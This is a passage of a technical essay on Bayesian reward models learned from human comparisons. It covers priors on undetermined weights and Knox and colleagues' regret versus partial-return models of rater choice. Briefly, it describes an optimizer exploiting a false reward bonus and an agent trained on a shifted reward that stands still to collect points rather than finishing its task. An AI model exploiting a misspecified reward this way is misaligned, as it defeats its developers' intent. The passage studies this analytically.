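The effect of an undetermined weight on a reward model depends on where the weight is in the model. Suppose a feature x is zero in every training response, its weight w has a Gaussian prior with variance 1, and a new response has x = 3. If the reward is linear, the feature contributes 3w. This contribution has mean zero and standard deviation 3, so at β = 1 the effective reward falls by 4.5, which is the warning a developer would want. Izmailov and colleagues note that models linear in their weights mostly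 avoid the problem, because their average prediction equals that of the best fit.

Now suppose the feature feeds a ReLU unit that adds max(0, 3w) to the reward. The average contribution is 1.2, although no rater has expressed a view on the feature. Pessimism at β = 1 reduces this to 0.48 but doesn't make it negative, since the unit can only add to the reward. An optimizer would still gain by including the feature. Other units may subtract from the reward, so the net effect in a whole network depends on which kind dominates rather than on evidence about the feature.

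Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that gives first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. It made their image classifiers considerably more robust, though they still did worse than an ordinary network in some tests. Using such a prior in a reward model would mean assuming that features absent from the training data barely matter. This would remove the false bonus from the ReLU unit, but also the useful warning from the linear reward. Sampling can't show which prior is right, because the comparisons contain no information about these directions.

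### The wrong model of human choice

More comparisons can't correct a likelihood that misdescribes how people choose. The posterior becomes narrower but settles on the wrong reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, examine a case that arises when people compare short clips of behaviour. The usual assumption is that they prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, called its partial return. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, meaning that its decisions were closer to the best available. When actions have predictable results,

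regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end)),

where V is the total future reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from a state.

One of their examples compares two driving clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, a car comes out of an unavoidable collision with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second, which has zero regret.

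A simpler case shows how more labels can narrow the posterior around a wrong value. An agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, but their regrets are 0 and 4. A rater who follows the regret model prefers the first clip 98% of the time. A reward model that assumes partial return will estimate a gap of about 4 between the partial returns, when the true gap is zero. With a flat prior, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.24 after 1,000 labels and 0.08 after 10,000. HMC could sample this posterior perfectly, with an R-hat of 1.00 and no divergent transitions, even though the posterior is centred near the wrong value.

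The mistaken assumption can change behaviour as well as scores. Under partial return, adding 2 to the reward for every step leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged. In this task, an agent trained on the altered reward would earn a point for each step it stands still, so it would never finish. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited data generated by regret always identify a reward with the right optimal behaviour, while unlimited data generated by partial return may not, for instance when episodes can differ in length. In a grid world whose true rewards the researchers knew, the regret model also predicted people's choices better than the partial return model and led to better policies.

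This error doesn't affect the usual language reward model. The two choice models are equivalent when both clips start from the same state, run to the end and have predictable transitions, as two complete responses to one prompt do. The error could matter when raters compare unfinished pieces of a longer task. Other errors in the likelihood, such as treating careless or divided raters as reliable, similarly concentrate a posterior on the wrong rewards.

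### Sampling a richer model

A defender of HMC can reply that none of this is an objection to sampling, because HMC needs only a log posterior and its gradient. A developer can replace the likelihood or the prior and run the same algorithm. For example, the developer can treat the rate of careless answers as an unknown parameter instead of fixing it at 10%, and use mixtures of preferences to represent raters who follow different orderings. A regret likelihood takes more work because V depends on the best possible behaviour under each sampled reward. Knox and colleagues approximated regret when learning rewards, and methods like ValueWalk, which samples the values directly, might avoid some of the planning.

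The reply is right that better assumptions can be sampled, but the comparisons may not show which assumptions are better. Regret is a sum over the steps of a clip, so a partial-return model that sets each step's reward to minus that step's regret gives exactly the same choice probabilities as the regret model. A flexible reward network can therefore fit the data equally well under either assumption, and held-out comparisons won't distinguish between them.

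Knox and colleagues could compare the two models on human choices because they had designed the task and knew its rewards. A developer could similarly ask raters to judge a few tasks with known rewards, estimate from their answers how they choose, and use that estimate as a prior when fitting the reward model. This would help only to the extent that raters judge the known tasks the way they judge the real ones.
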